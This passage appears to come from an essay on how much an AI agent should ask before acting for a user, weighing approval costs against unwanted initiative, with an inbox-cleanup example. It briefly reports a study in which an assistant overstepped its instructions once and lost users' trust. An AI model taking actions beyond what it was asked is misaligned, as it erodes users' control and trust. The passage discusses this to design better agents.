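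Defenders of delegation object that constant checking removes the point of having an agent. A user who has to approve everything "has not delegated anything", Liu writes. The people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each one. At that pace, a user would need almost nine hours to approve deleting 4,000 emails one by one.

This is a strong argument against asking about every action, but not against asking about some. A simple program that Liu wrote for the booking test satisfied the user every time without asking an unnecessary question, because the user's instructions stated exactly which decisions she wanted to make. Real users seldom do that. Unwanted initiative also has a drawback, since participants in the study by Oh and colleagues trusted an assistant less after it overstepped once, even when the result was useful.

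Without asking, the agent could list the urgent messages in her inbox and archive the old newsletters. It could then ask her once, before Saturday, whether to delete the archived newsletters. It would group them by sender and show any that mention a booking separately. If she was too busy packing to answer, the newsletters would still be there when she got back.
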